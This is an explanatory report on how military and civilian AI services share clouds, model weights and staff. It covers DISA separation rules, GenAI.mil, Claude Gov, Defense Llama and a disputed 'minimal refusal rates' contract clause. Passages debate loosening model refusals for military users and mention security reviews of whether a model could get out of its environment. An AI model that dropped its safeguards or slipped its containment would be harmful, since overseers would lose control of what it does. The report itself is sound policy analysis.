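# Shared Infrastructure Between Military and Civilian AI, and the Risks of Putting Them Together

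## What can military and civilian AI services share?

Armed forces use some of the same artificial intelligence (AI) models that companies sell to the public, and they do part of that work on cloud services that banks, shops and government offices also use. The practice has spread quickly in the United States. In May 2026 the US Defense Department (also called the Department of War) announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the three largest cloud companies.

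Military and civilian AI services can share several different things, and the risks depend on which. An air force and an airline may rent machines in the same building but run unrelated models, or they may run the same model in buildings a continent apart. A fire in a shared building stops the work of everyone inside it but doesn't harm copies of the model elsewhere, whereas a defect in a shared model is present wherever a copy runs.

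### Models and clouds

A general-purpose AI model is a network of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number, commonly called a weight (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). During training, the model processes very large collections of text, images or other data, and software adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The finished weights are stored as computer files. Developing a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the files costs very little, and each copy can run independently in a different place.

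Inference is running a finished model to answer a request. It reads the weights without changing them, so a model learns nothing lasting from a conversation unless someone later trains it on the record. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to alter its knowledge or behaviour. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends, and its effects are also stored in the weights.

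External safeguards are filters, monitors and account checks that run outside the model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents out models from many developers through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for activity that breaks the company's terms or those of a model's developer. When someone moves a model, its safety training moves with it as part of the weights, but the model runs without filters unless the new operator installs some.

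A cloud provider rents out computers in its own data centres, and a tenant is a customer whose data and programs run on those shared machines. Logical separation uses software and encryption to keep tenants apart on shared hardware. Physical separation gives them different hardware, rooms or buildings. An air gap goes further by leaving the system with no network connection to the public internet.

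Providers also group their data centres into availability zones and regions. AWS's *Availability Zones* defines a zone as one or more data centres with their own power, cooling and network links. A region is an area with several zones, spaced up to about 100 kilometres apart so that a flood or power cut in one should spare the others.

### The layers of a service

A working AI service depends on at least seven things that military and civilian users may or may not have in common.

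| Layer | What sharing it means | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Building and power | Both groups' machines stand on one site and draw on the same electricity and cooling. | A fire, power cut or attack stops both services. |
| Hardware | Both groups' programs run on the same processors and memory. | A flaw exposes one tenant's data to another, or heavy demand from one group slows the other. |
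| Cloud platform and login system | The same software hands out machines and checks who may use them. | One outage or one powerful stolen credential affects both groups. |
| Serving software | The same programs queue requests, load the weights and return answers. | A faulty update breaks both services or weakens their safeguards. |
| Weights | Both services run on identical numbers. | Each error or hidden weakness appears in both, and a thief who copies one set holds the other too. |
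| Fine-tuning process | The same tools or examples shape both versions, or one group's data help to train the other's model. | Bad examples spoil both versions, or secrets surface in public answers. |
| Maintenance staff | The same people can enter or change both systems. | One mistake or one disloyal employee harms both. |

It can be hard to tell from outside whether military and civilian services share a data centre. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) points out that cloud systems route work among sites according to demand, so neither an attacker nor an independent observer can easily tell which site is processing what. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and cut people off from banking and food-delivery apps. According to Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, no public information shows that any armed force was using those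 sites. There is better evidence of military use in the Netherlands, where the same analysis cites reports that the Israeli military stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud and ran an OpenAI language model.

A provider can separate some layers of its infrastructure and share others. AWS has two GovCloud regions in the United States for agencies and contractors with sensitive but unclassified data. It physically isolates these regions from its others, gives them their own network and login system, and lets only vetted US citizens administer them. AWS's *Partitions* describes the company's commercial, Chinese and government regions as separate partitions, and login credentials from one do not work in another.

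AWS's commercial regions, by contrast, share a single control system for login permissions, located in Northern Virginia. A failure there could block permission changes worldwide, but each region keeps its own copy of the existing permissions and can still admit users. The government regions have their own control system on the US west coast.

GovCloud is still linked to the commercial side of AWS in some ways. Every GovCloud account is billed through a standard AWS account, which is also the only place the customer can see reports of its activity and usage. The network addresses of GovCloud services can be reached from the public internet, although only GovCloud customers can use the services. GovCloud therefore has separate buildings, logins and staff, but it is not air-gapped. It also offers many of the same services as the commercial regions, so a bug in shared code could affect both.

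The upper layers often belong to different companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, reached the Defense Department's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir, which operated the secure software platform, and AWS, which supplied the cloud. In its Bedrock service, AWS keeps each developer's models in accounts that the developer cannot enter. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* rules out sharing customers' data with developers or using it to train models. A customer who fine-tunes a model on Bedrock gets a private copy, so two customers can start from identical weights and end up with different models.

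These are a provider's descriptions of its own service, and a customer has to take much of them on trust. The separation that protects a military customer's secrets from the developer also prevents the developer from monitoring how its model behaves in military use.

### One question on two paths

The following example is an illustration. It describes no particular product, and real services differ in the details.

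Suppose a mechanic at an airline and a mechanic at an air base both ask an AI service what usually causes a certain hydraulic pump to lose pressure. The subject is realistic enough, since Clegg (2024) wrote in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* that Oracle was building on Llama, a model whose weights Meta publishes, to summarize aircraft maintenance documents for technicians.

The airline mechanic types the question into a consumer chatbot. It crosses the public internet to a commercial data centre, where a login system checks the account and a filter screens the text. Serving software then passes the question to a group of chips that hold the weights and run inference to produce an answer. A second filter may check the answer before it goes back. The company may keep a record of the exchange and, if its terms allow, use it in later training.

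The air force mechanic puts the same question to a military service behind an air gap, which runs a version of the same model.

| Step | Consumer chatbot | Military service | How the two relate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Public internet | Closed military network | Separate |
| Login | Consumer account | Military account | Separate |
| Building and chips | Commercial data centre | Data centre for classified work | Separate |
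| Cloud platform | The provider's commercial installation | A second installation of much the same software | Copy |
| Serving software | Current version | The version that staff brought in at the last update | Copy |
| Filters and monitoring | The developer's rules for the public | Rules for the military customer | Separate |
| Weights | Public model | The same numbers, which staff carried in as files | Copy |
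| Fine-tuning | None beyond the developer's own | Optional extra training on military manuals | Separate |
| People | Developer's and provider's staff | Security-cleared operators, but the same engineers trained the original model | Partly the same |

The two paths may share more on an unclassified military network. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), the unclassified networks of US intelligence agencies run on the same internet and in the same commercial data centres that the public uses. In the table, the network and the building would change from "separate" to "same". By design, the agencies' classified networks never connect to the public internet, and their data centres are physically separate.

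The row for weights is the easiest to misread. An air gap blocks traffic between two systems but does not change the weights, so a copy running behind one still has every trait of the original, including its knowledge, its mistakes, the requests it refuses, and any undiscovered weaknesses. Fine-tuning may later change some of these traits.

Anyone with an account, including a hostile government, can also look for weaknesses in the public model and expect at least some of them to exist in the sealed copy. If the developer corrects the public model, the sealed copy keeps the fault until someone brings in new weights or adds a safeguard around the old ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after release, so the developer of a model such as Llama cannot even withdraw a faulty version.

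### Why armed forces buy commercial AI

Military and civilian users first came to share cloud computing. In December 2022 the Defense Department awarded the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract, worth up to $9 billion, to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. Copp and O'Brien (2022) reported that a long legal fight over an earlier contract had forced the military to start again. The department wanted services at all levels of classification, at commercial prices or better, and listed "commercial parity" among the benefits, which suggests that military users would get much the same cloud as everyone else. DefenseScoop (2026) described a May 2026 draft for a larger successor, a single cloud marketplace with more support for AI. By September the department was seeking bids for a ten-year contract worth up to $21.6 billion, according to GovCon Wire's *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint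 Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ*.

When the four companies won the 2022 contract, some leading AI developers still had rules against military work, which they loosened over the next few years. Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned "military and warfare" by name. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) reported that the company had removed those words but kept a ban on developing or using weapons. OpenAI said it wanted to allow some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. It is unclear how much the old ban had achieved, because OpenAI had earlier declined to say whether it would enforce the ban, and US military personnel already appeared to be using ChatGPT for paperwork.

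Later in 2024 Anthropic wrote exceptions to its usage policy into contracts with selected government agencies, letting them use Claude for lawful foreign intelligence analysis. In November Meta opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors. Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, reported that AWS and Microsoft were hosting the model on secure clouds and that the contractor Scale AI was fine-tuning it for tasks such as planning operations. Buzatu notes that Meta still kept language against military use in its public policy.

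In February 2025, Google also dropped its promises not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, as Fortune reported in *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In *Responsible AI*, Google argued that "democracies should lead in AI development" and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to build AI that supports national security. It also promised to consider whether a project needed custom research or relied on widely available technology, but did not say which would count in the project's favor.

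The armed forces had their own reasons to want these models. Buzatu argues that commercial firms can supply more advanced models, computing power and engineering support than governments could build themselves at a comparable speed. Speed probably matters more than cost, though cost plays a part because each new leading model is expensive to develop. The price of one model would hardly deter the US government, since the White House has approved a request for $9 billion in chips for its spy agencies.

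In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department of War (2026) told its AI office to get the newest models to military users within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. A military programme that trained its own models from scratch would struggle to keep that pace. The timetable also leaves little time for civilian use to reveal a new model's faults before soldiers depend on it. Pete Hegseth, who signed the strategy, accepted this kind of trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model does what people intend.

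Military and civilian AI services can also share chips. In May 2026 Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, called computing power a bottleneck. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute 'bottleneck' that could hinder AI proliferation*, he said that network use had quadrupled during the war with Iran and that AI agents, programs that carry out multistep tasks, had processed 894 million tokens, or fragments of text, a day. The January strategy relies on the hundreds of billions of dollars that private companies are investing in AI.

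However, private investment does not quickly help the classified side. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the CIA and the National Security Agency had trouble testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT because their classified clouds lacked the Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips those versions need. Companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre for classified work, and Congress had not yet approved the $9 billion. One way around the shortage was to move certain problems to the unclassified networks, where the commercial data centres are, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose classified information.

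## How do military versions of public AI models differ from the consumer ones?

Companies and officials have described fairly openly where the military versions of public AI models run and what happens to users' data, but they have revealed little about whether the models themselves differ. A company can run a copy of its public model on a government cloud with separate logins, filters and documents, without changing any weights. It can also fine-tune the copy so that it answers differently. OpenAI calls the version it supplies a "custom version", which could describe either product.

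The table lists the main deployments on the public record. GenAI.mil is the Defense Department's website for AI tools. Maven is a system from the contractor Palantir that helps military staff sort intelligence and find targets.

| Military version | Where it runs | Are the weights public ones? | Stated changes | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini for Government | GenAI.mil, for sensitive unclassified data | Reportedly a modified public model | Looks things up in documents and Google Search | Model version, any retraining |
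| ChatGPT Mil | Government cloud, through GenAI.mil | A "custom version" of ChatGPT | Safeguards that support "all lawful uses" | Model version, what it refuses |
| Grok for Government | GenAI.mil | Reportedly a modified public model | Customizable workspaces and saved procedures | Model version, safeguards |
| ChatGPT on classified networks | Cloud only, including Maven | Unstated | Keeps safety training and OpenAI's own filters | Contract text on refusals |
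| Grok on classified networks | Maven | Unstated | None | Almost everything |
| Claude Gov | Classified networks, which the department is moving to other models | A separate set of Claude models | Refuses less when handling classified material | Refusal rates, training method |
| Defense Llama | Government-controlled systems | Fine-tuned from weights that Meta published | Extra training on military doctrine and law | The new weights |

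### GenAI.mil

The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil on 9 December 2025 with a single product, Google's Gemini for Government. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) offered it to all military personnel, civilian staff and contractors. CDAO's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) lists the product's clearance as Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data.

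Gemini for Government can find relevant documents and web pages and add them to a question before the model answers. This changes the model's input but not its weights. CDAO said the method "dramatically" reduces false answers but gave no figures. The web pages come from Google Search, so a service that the department presents as secure also relies on a public search engine. The announcement doesn't explain how search queries leave the secure system or who can see them.

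ChatGPT took much longer to arrive. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced the plan on 9 February, but the department launched ChatGPT Mil more than six months later, on 31 August, although it wants new models in military hands within 30 days of their public release. Later updates may go faster now that the surrounding system exists. The department also launched Grok for Government, a version of the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, on 31 August. Breaking Defense's *ChatGPT will be available to 3 million military users on GenAI.mil* (2026) had described Grok as already live in February, but Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reported that officials had announced no deployment since signing an agreement for it in December.

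Much of the delay seems to have come from security work. A former defense official told Nextgov that the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment for a new model. The National Security Agency then looks for ways attackers could get in or the model could get out. Staff must also find computing power, keep track of each user's permissions, gather data for the model to use and anticipate what people will ask.

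None of those steps requires further training, and public descriptions don't establish whether ChatGPT Mil has the same weights as a public model. A defense official told Nextgov that ChatGPT Mil was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model". But the official was explaining why sensitive data needs its own environment, and a second copy of identical weights in a closed cloud would also fit. Breaking Defense called all three products modified versions of public models but didn't describe the modifications. OpenAI mentioned safeguards "at the model and platform level", which could include changes to the weights. ChatGPT Mil is probably closer to a copy of a public model than to a heavily retrained one, but the Department of War didn't give a version number when it launched the product.

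OpenAI was clearer about data, promising to keep whatever data users process on GenAI.mil inside the government environment and not to use it to train its public or commercial models. This rules out data flowing from military users to the public model, but doesn't limit what passes from the public model to the military one.

The new products have features familiar from the consumer versions. ChatGPT Mil has chat, files, projects and custom GPTs, which are saved sets of instructions and documents for a particular task. Grok for Government offers fast and slow reasoning modes, customizable workspaces and reusable "playbooks", according to MeriTalk. In *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, Vincent (2026) cites a person familiar with OpenAI's work who said staff could use ChatGPT Mil for repetitive jobs such as filling in travel forms. OpenAI and Pentagon officials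 told Nextgov that they didn't want to use the site's models for combat.

In some ways the military products do less than the consumer ones. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official who said staff could not build agents on GenAI.mil, connect other software to it or use it inside their email. The official pays for Claude at home, and estimated that 20 minutes with it did the work of four hours on government systems. This is one person's impression, and it partly conflicts with CDAO's count of hundreds of thousands of AI agents on the site in its first six months. The official and CDAO may define "agent" differently. CDAO's total could include sets of saved instructions that run only inside the website and cannot act in anyone's inbox.

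Official user numbers have grown quickly. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, put them at 1.5 million in June 2026, compared with 80,000 AI users the previous December (DefenseScoop, 2026). *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) put the total at 1.7 million by the end of August, in a workforce of about 3 million. Most of the growth came early, as the site's claimed total had already reached 1.1 million in February. These figures include people who tried the site only once, so they don't measure how much daily work depends on it.

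### The 2025 prototype contracts

The companies' deeper work with the military began with four contracts in the summer of 2025. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each received a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI agents for national security missions. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a procurement record of OpenAI's agreement, lists only about $2 million of that maximum as committed by the end of March 2026.

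The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (September 2026) described more than 400 pages of paperwork from these deals. The outlet had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, and the government blacked out large parts of many of the documents. All four contracts refer to "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for areas such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The department could give the companies test questions based on military work and brief them on its operations and the threats it faces. In return, the companies would report on how their models performed, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of future models.

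Refinement could mean fine-tuning a separate military model or improving the main model that the public also uses. The first reading fits OpenAI's 2025 announcement, reported by The Washington Times, that it intended to offer custom models for national security. But under the contract, the military briefings were meant to inform the "development / release of technologies", with no stated restriction to military products. OpenAI's promise about training covers data that users process on GenAI.mil, so it doesn't clearly cover the test questions and briefings that the company receives under this contract.

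A 27 February 2026 amendment to OpenAI's contract provides for company engineers to work inside the armed forces, including at the commands that run military operations. The amendment has a section on "System Oversight" that the government redacted completely. The Intercept found no such section in the documents from Google and xAI. This doesn't prove that those companies have weaker oversight, because The Intercept was still waiting for their contracts for classified networks.

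Other military uses of these models are even harder to trace. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, reported a $3.5 million deal with the military's cyberwarfare branch. Only people who log in to a government procurement site can see the contract's details.

### Classified networks and Maven

Project Maven started as a pilot in which technology companies helped develop AI that sifts drone and satellite footage. Military leaders credit it with greatly shortening the time needed to identify and strike targets, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies, combines many more kinds of information, and language models help its users search and summarize them. Maven is therefore much closer to combat than GenAI.mil.

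Until 2026 the department relied on Claude for this classified work. It began replacing Claude after a dispute with Anthropic over contract limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and DW reported in May that ChatGPT and other systems would take over on the classified networks. Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the work had moved by 10 September and that Maven had switched months earlier. He said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than both. Michael was defending the switch while Anthropic was fighting the department in court, so his comparison isn't neutral, but his account does show that Palantir's software can run on different companies' models and that the choice of model affects what users get.

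Michael didn't name the model versions in Maven, but OpenAI has described its general approach. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) states that its classified service runs only in the cloud, behind filters that the company operates and updates, and that the department doesn't receive "guardrails off" models or models without safety training. If this is accurate, the classified version has both filters and safety training, as the consumer version does, although either could be set to allow more than it does for consumers.

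OpenAI also claimed that other AI companies had reduced or removed their safeguards in national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. It named no company and gave no evidence, and it had an interest in making its own deal look safer. xAI has apparently published nothing comparable about Grok in Maven, so outsiders can't check whether the claim is true of xAI.

The division between office tools and classified systems may not last. Cameron Stanley, the department's AI chief, said the department was considering taking GenAI.mil to higher classification levels, according to ExecutiveGov (2026).

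### Claude Gov

Claude Gov is the clearest case of a company acknowledging that it changed a model's behaviour for national security customers. Anthropic announced the set of models in June 2025 for agencies that work with classified information, and said the models refuse less when handling it. *Pentagon Awards AI Contracts to OpenAI, xAI, Google, and Anthropic* lists Claude Gov as Anthropic's product under the prototype contracts.

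The standard model caused trouble because of how it handled documents with secrecy markings. When a user gives a consumer chatbot such a document, it could be a leak, so declining to work on it may be the responsible choice. But intelligence analysts read these documents all day, and a model that refuses to work on them because of the markings would be useless for the job, even when the request is harmless.

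Anthropic's description is narrow, since it concerns classified material and doesn't mention weapons or targets. The announcement didn't include refusal rates or explain whether the change came from fine-tuning or from instructions added before each request. It is also unclear how the models behaved in war. The Intercept cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Claude in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked whether the company's tools had played a part in a strike that killed 120 schoolchildren on the first day of the war, and said he didn't know.

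### Military products built on Llama

Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama and retrain them. In November 2024 the contractor Scale AI announced Defense Llama, which it made by fine-tuning Llama 3 on material that included military doctrine and the law of armed conflict. Scale AI offered it only inside government-controlled systems. Much of the US military's work with generative AI then consisted of small projects and tests, according to Fortune (2024).

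Outsiders know exactly which model Defense Llama started from and can study that model in detail. But Scale AI kept the fine-tuned weights private, so they can't compare the two models directly to measure how the extra training changed refusals. For ChatGPT Mil, the public can see neither the consumer model's weights nor the military version's.

Open weights also let people build military versions that the developer never approved. In the same month, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes of the People's Liberation Army, had adapted an early Llama model into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. Meta said its terms prohibited this use, but it had no technical means of stopping the researchers because they were running their own copy.

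### The "minimal refusal rates" dispute

OpenAI may also have agreed to make models for the military that rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes version P00003 of OpenAI's prototype contract, which expanded the 2025 deal. This version required the company to test, evaluate and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for "national security problem sets". It defined these as models that OpenAI builds for national security work and that "have minimal refusal rates". It did not specify the problems or which requests the models should stop refusing.

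A separate document, which OpenAI and the government both signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that the company accepted the contents of P00003 that day. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final contracts and no drafts, and none of the papers it received is marked as a draft.

When the outlet asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed and executed version. Hours later, after the reporters had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told them to disregard the confirmation because the department needed more time to look into it. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then said the document might be a draft but he wasn't sure. He promised a full explanation, then stopped replying. Some days later, the Justice Department lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct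 one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company had "never agreed to contract language requiring 'minimal refusal rates'" and that the text seemed to be an earlier draft from the department, which OpenAI had rejected. The Defense Department's spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase did not appear in any "active" contract with OpenAI. Unlike OpenAI's statement, his would be true even if the clause had been in force for three weeks in February before a later version replaced it.

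If OpenAI is right, the government released the wrong text, and the signatures of 6 February belong to a different one with the same number. This could happen if the parties used one number for the drafts and the final version. But it would also mean that officials who handle information requests picked the wrong document, cleared it for release and then gave their own lawyer reason to call it genuine. The final text would settle the matter, but neither side appears to have published it since September. The procurement record on HigherGov shows that the parties extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027, and raised its recorded value by one dollar, but it doesn't include the wording.

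The next version of the contract, from 27 February, extended OpenAI's work to classified networks. It has the same heading about testing and refining Mission Models, but the government blacked out everything beneath it, so the definition could have been repeated, softened or dropped. OpenAI said the next day that it wasn't supplying models without safety training, but we can't tell from this which of the three happened, because safety training can also teach a model to accept more requests.

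The papers are good evidence that the Defense Department wanted a model that seldom refuses, since OpenAI, in its denial, attributes the wording to the department. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI agreed, because it flatly denies this despite the signature. They don't show that the company delivered such a model, or that the versions of ChatGPT on GenAI.mil and in Maven are Mission Models.

### Should a military model refuse less?

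Consumer models refuse much ordinary military work. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. This is sensible for a public model, because OpenAI can't check the intentions of hundreds of millions of users, and hardly any of them have a lawful reason to plan an airstrike. A targeting officer has a lawful reason and works on a network that has already verified their identity. Even The Intercept, which is critical of the contracts, accepts that a model for spying and targeting would need much looser safeguards to be of any use.

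Refusals can also make it harder to protect civilians. A planner who asks how far a bomb's blast will reach may be trying to spare a nearby clinic, and a model that refuses to discuss bombs at all can't help.

These arguments support fewer refusals of lawful work, which is a more limited goal than the "minimal refusal rates" in the clause that The Intercept published. Suppose soldiers send a model 1,000 requests, 50 of which would break the law of armed conflict. A model that refuses only those 50 has a refusal rate of 5%, so it would fit the clause less well than a model that refuses nothing. A contract could avoid this problem by setting separate rates for lawful and unlawful requests, but the published clause does not distinguish between them.

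Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the clause probably meant a model with "little or no safeguards". This is the most worrying interpretation, and she may be right about what the department had in mind, but the phrase alone isn't enough to establish that. Filters and account monitoring can still operate around a model that refuses almost nothing, and OpenAI says its own remain in place. However, if the company adjusts a filter for military customers, it might let through the same requests the model has learned to accept.

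Khlaaf also objects to private companies deciding what a model may do in war, whether by recommending targets or by setting limits on how a state uses it. Although companies currently build the safeguards she worries are missing, she argues that limiting the use of force is the state's responsibility, and that independent experts should judge the risks instead of the firms that sell the models. Those experts would first need to know which requests the military versions refuse, which neither the companies nor the Defense Department has made public.

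## What separation do cloud rules for military data require?

An AI service such as Gemini for Government must meet the Defense Department's separation rules before the department can put it on a commercial company's cloud. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) writes these rules and often revises them. The January 2025 edition of DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets them out in detail, though the current edition dates from 30 June 2026. *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), by InfusionPoints, a consultancy that prepares cloud companies for assessment, describes the latest changes as limited and mainly about staff and facilities.

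DISA grades cloud services by impact level, based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss or exposure could do. There are four levels because DISA merged the old levels 1 and 3 into 2 and 4, according to Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026).

| Impact level | Data | Separation from public tenants | Network | Provider's staff with access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and other low-risk unclassified data | Logical | Public internet | Any nationality |
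| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, including some that supports military operations | Logical, with proof that it works | Private link for users on the department's main unclassified network | US citizens, nationals and permanent residents |
| 5 | More sensitive unclassified data and unclassified national security systems | Physical | As for level 4 | As for level 4 |
| 6 | Classified data up to secret | Physical, in buildings cleared for classified work | Private links to the department's secret network | US citizens with a clearance |

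Controlled unclassified information, such as some personnel records, isn't secret, but a law or government policy requires or permits agencies to restrict who sees it. The guide doesn't cover data above the secret level, and the intelligence agencies offer separate cloud services for it.

One company can have approval for different levels in different cloud regions. According to AWS, DISA has approved Amazon's ordinary regions in the eastern and western United States for level 2, its GovCloud regions for levels 4 and 5, and its Secret Region for level 6.

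### Where software is enough

On an ordinary cloud server, a program called a hypervisor divides one physical computer into several virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer. The hypervisor gives every tenant a share of the memory and processor time and stops it from reading the others' memory. Similar software divides the network and storage. This is called logical separation, and it works as long as the software has no serious flaw and nobody misuses the provider's administrative tools.

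DISA names both of those dangers and adds a legal one. If police seize a disk because of another customer's actions, they may also take military data stored on it.

At level 2, DISA accepts these risks and requires only the civilian government's standard. At level 4, a provider must show that one customer can't reach the data, network or virtual machines of another on the same hardware, and must watch for attempts to do so. It must also be able to answer a search warrant for one customer's data without releasing anyone else's. Most customers of level 4 clouds are government bodies and their contractors, but DISA can also approve a service that has other commercial customers.

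### Where the hardware must be separate

At level 5, the provider has to keep military data on different hardware from that of the public and of state and local governments. Civilian federal agencies can share the military's hardware. The Army and the State Department could use the same server, separated only by software, and DISA allows this even for secret data at level 6.

A customer can also rent a dedicated host, a server reserved for that customer alone. Other customers don't share its processor, but the host may still use the public cloud's network, storage and management systems. DISA counts the network and management systems as part of the infrastructure, and it authorizes only clouds that serve the department or the federal government at level 5. A dedicated host in an ordinary public region probably wouldn't qualify.

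DISA's separation rules apply to physical space only at level 6, so a level 5 cloud can share a data centre, power and cooling with civilian machines. DISA treats some equipment in commercial data centres as "virtually" on military premises. The provider must keep this equipment in a cage or a separate room, or at least in locked cabinets, with controlled entry, cameras and an intrusion alarm. These measures help prevent theft but don't protect the equipment from a fire in nearby machines.

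The rules for level 5 aren't entirely consistent. The level 5 section requires physical separation from the public, but a general passage just before it accepts logical separation from other unclassified clouds at levels 2, 4 and 5. Following the specific rule is safer, and it matches the wording for level 6. However, DISA noted in January 2025 that it was reviewing the level 5 section with the National Security Agency (NSA), so the requirement may have changed.

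Level 6 comes closest to a full air gap. The cloud's processing, storage and management systems must form a closed environment, and users reach it through the department's secret network or other approved circuits. But DISA expects this environment to be "an exact or close copy" of the provider's commercial cloud, so the two can still share bugs.

### Network links

Levels 4 and 5 are less isolated than their private links suggest. Traffic from the department's main unclassified network passes through a cloud access point, a set of firewalls and monitoring devices at the edge of that network. The access point mainly protects the military network from the cloud. It doesn't protect the program running in the cloud, so the customer or the provider has to, depending on who controls that part of the service.

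The private link doesn't take the cloud off the internet either. DISA notes that anyone on the internet can reach the outer address of a commercial or federal cloud, even one with level 4 or 5 approval, unless the provider built it for the department alone. Reaching that address doesn't give someone access, and DISA's reviewers check that the internet side can't become a back door into the military network. Administrators' commands are another way in, so military customers must keep them separate from ordinary data traffic (STIG Viewer, 2024).

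A service at level 4 or 5 must also be able to work if the department disconnects from the internet during a conflict or a cyberattack. The Google Search feature in Gemini for Government would presumably stop, or use only stored pages, while the model kept running.

### Who holds the keys

Encryption scrambles stored data so that only someone with the right key can read it. DISA wants the military customer to have sole control of the keys from creation to destruction. The customer can keep the keys in a device on the military's own network, rent a device at the provider that only the customer manages, or use one of the provider's NSA-approved key services.

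Controlling the encryption keys gives the customer some protection from the provider's employees. It also makes it easier to clean up a spill, in which classified or controlled information ends up on a system not approved to hold it. In a cloud, copies of a file can be spread over many disks that other tenants are using, so nobody can just remove a disk and shred it. Instead, the customer can make every encrypted copy unreadable by destroying the key, without the provider's help and without revealing to the provider that the data was there.

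Encrypting stored data does much less to protect data in use. A processor ordinarily needs readable data, so information may sit unencrypted in the memory of a running virtual machine. The user's question and the AI model's weights must also be in usable form while the model generates an answer. Controlling the encryption keys therefore protects saved conversations better than conversations in progress.

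DISA also allows an exception for finished applications that can't work with keys the customer controls. The customer may still use them after analysing the risk with the data's owners, but an official then has to accept that there may be no reliable way to destroy the data later.

### Where the data can be

A provider must keep all data it stores or processes for the department in places under the exclusive legal jurisdiction of the United States. In practice this means the 50 states, the District of Columbia, the outlying US territories, or military premises. A base abroad may count, depending on the agreement with the host country. The official responsible for the system can authorise another location, and the contracting officer must then notify the provider in writing.

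The rule has one standing exception. Delivery networks, which keep copies of web content close to users, may store nonsensitive military data anywhere in the world. They have to send requests for sensitive data back to a site under US jurisdiction.

As well as checking that the data centre is in the US, the customer must check the provider's terms to make sure that no other country has legal power over the data there. The customer relies on the provider to supply and update the list of locations.

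### Who can work on the system

The staff rules have changed more than any others. In January 2025, DISA barred foreign nationals without US permanent residence from systems at levels 4 and 5. ProPublica revealed that year that Microsoft had worked around this kind of restriction by having engineers in China maintain the department's systems while "digital escorts" in the United States supervised them. The department then revised the guide to allow only people from "non-adversarial countries" to work on its cloud systems. It also required escorts to understand the technology and providers to log the engineers' commands. This revision banned engineers in China but appeared to accept supervised foreign engineers from elsewhere.

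The June 2026 edition seems to close most of that opening. InfusionPoints reports that everyone with access to the systems now counts as an administrator, and that at levels 4, 5 and 6 all of them need the background investigation that DISA earlier set as the minimum for secret work. Escorts can accompany cleaners or repair workers who have no electronic access, but an engineer who logs in must still be vetted, even with an escort. Investigations depend on the government's timetable, so InfusionPoints advises companies to record any gaps and agree temporary access with the responsible official. The consultancy sells help with this work, but the delays it describes are plausible.

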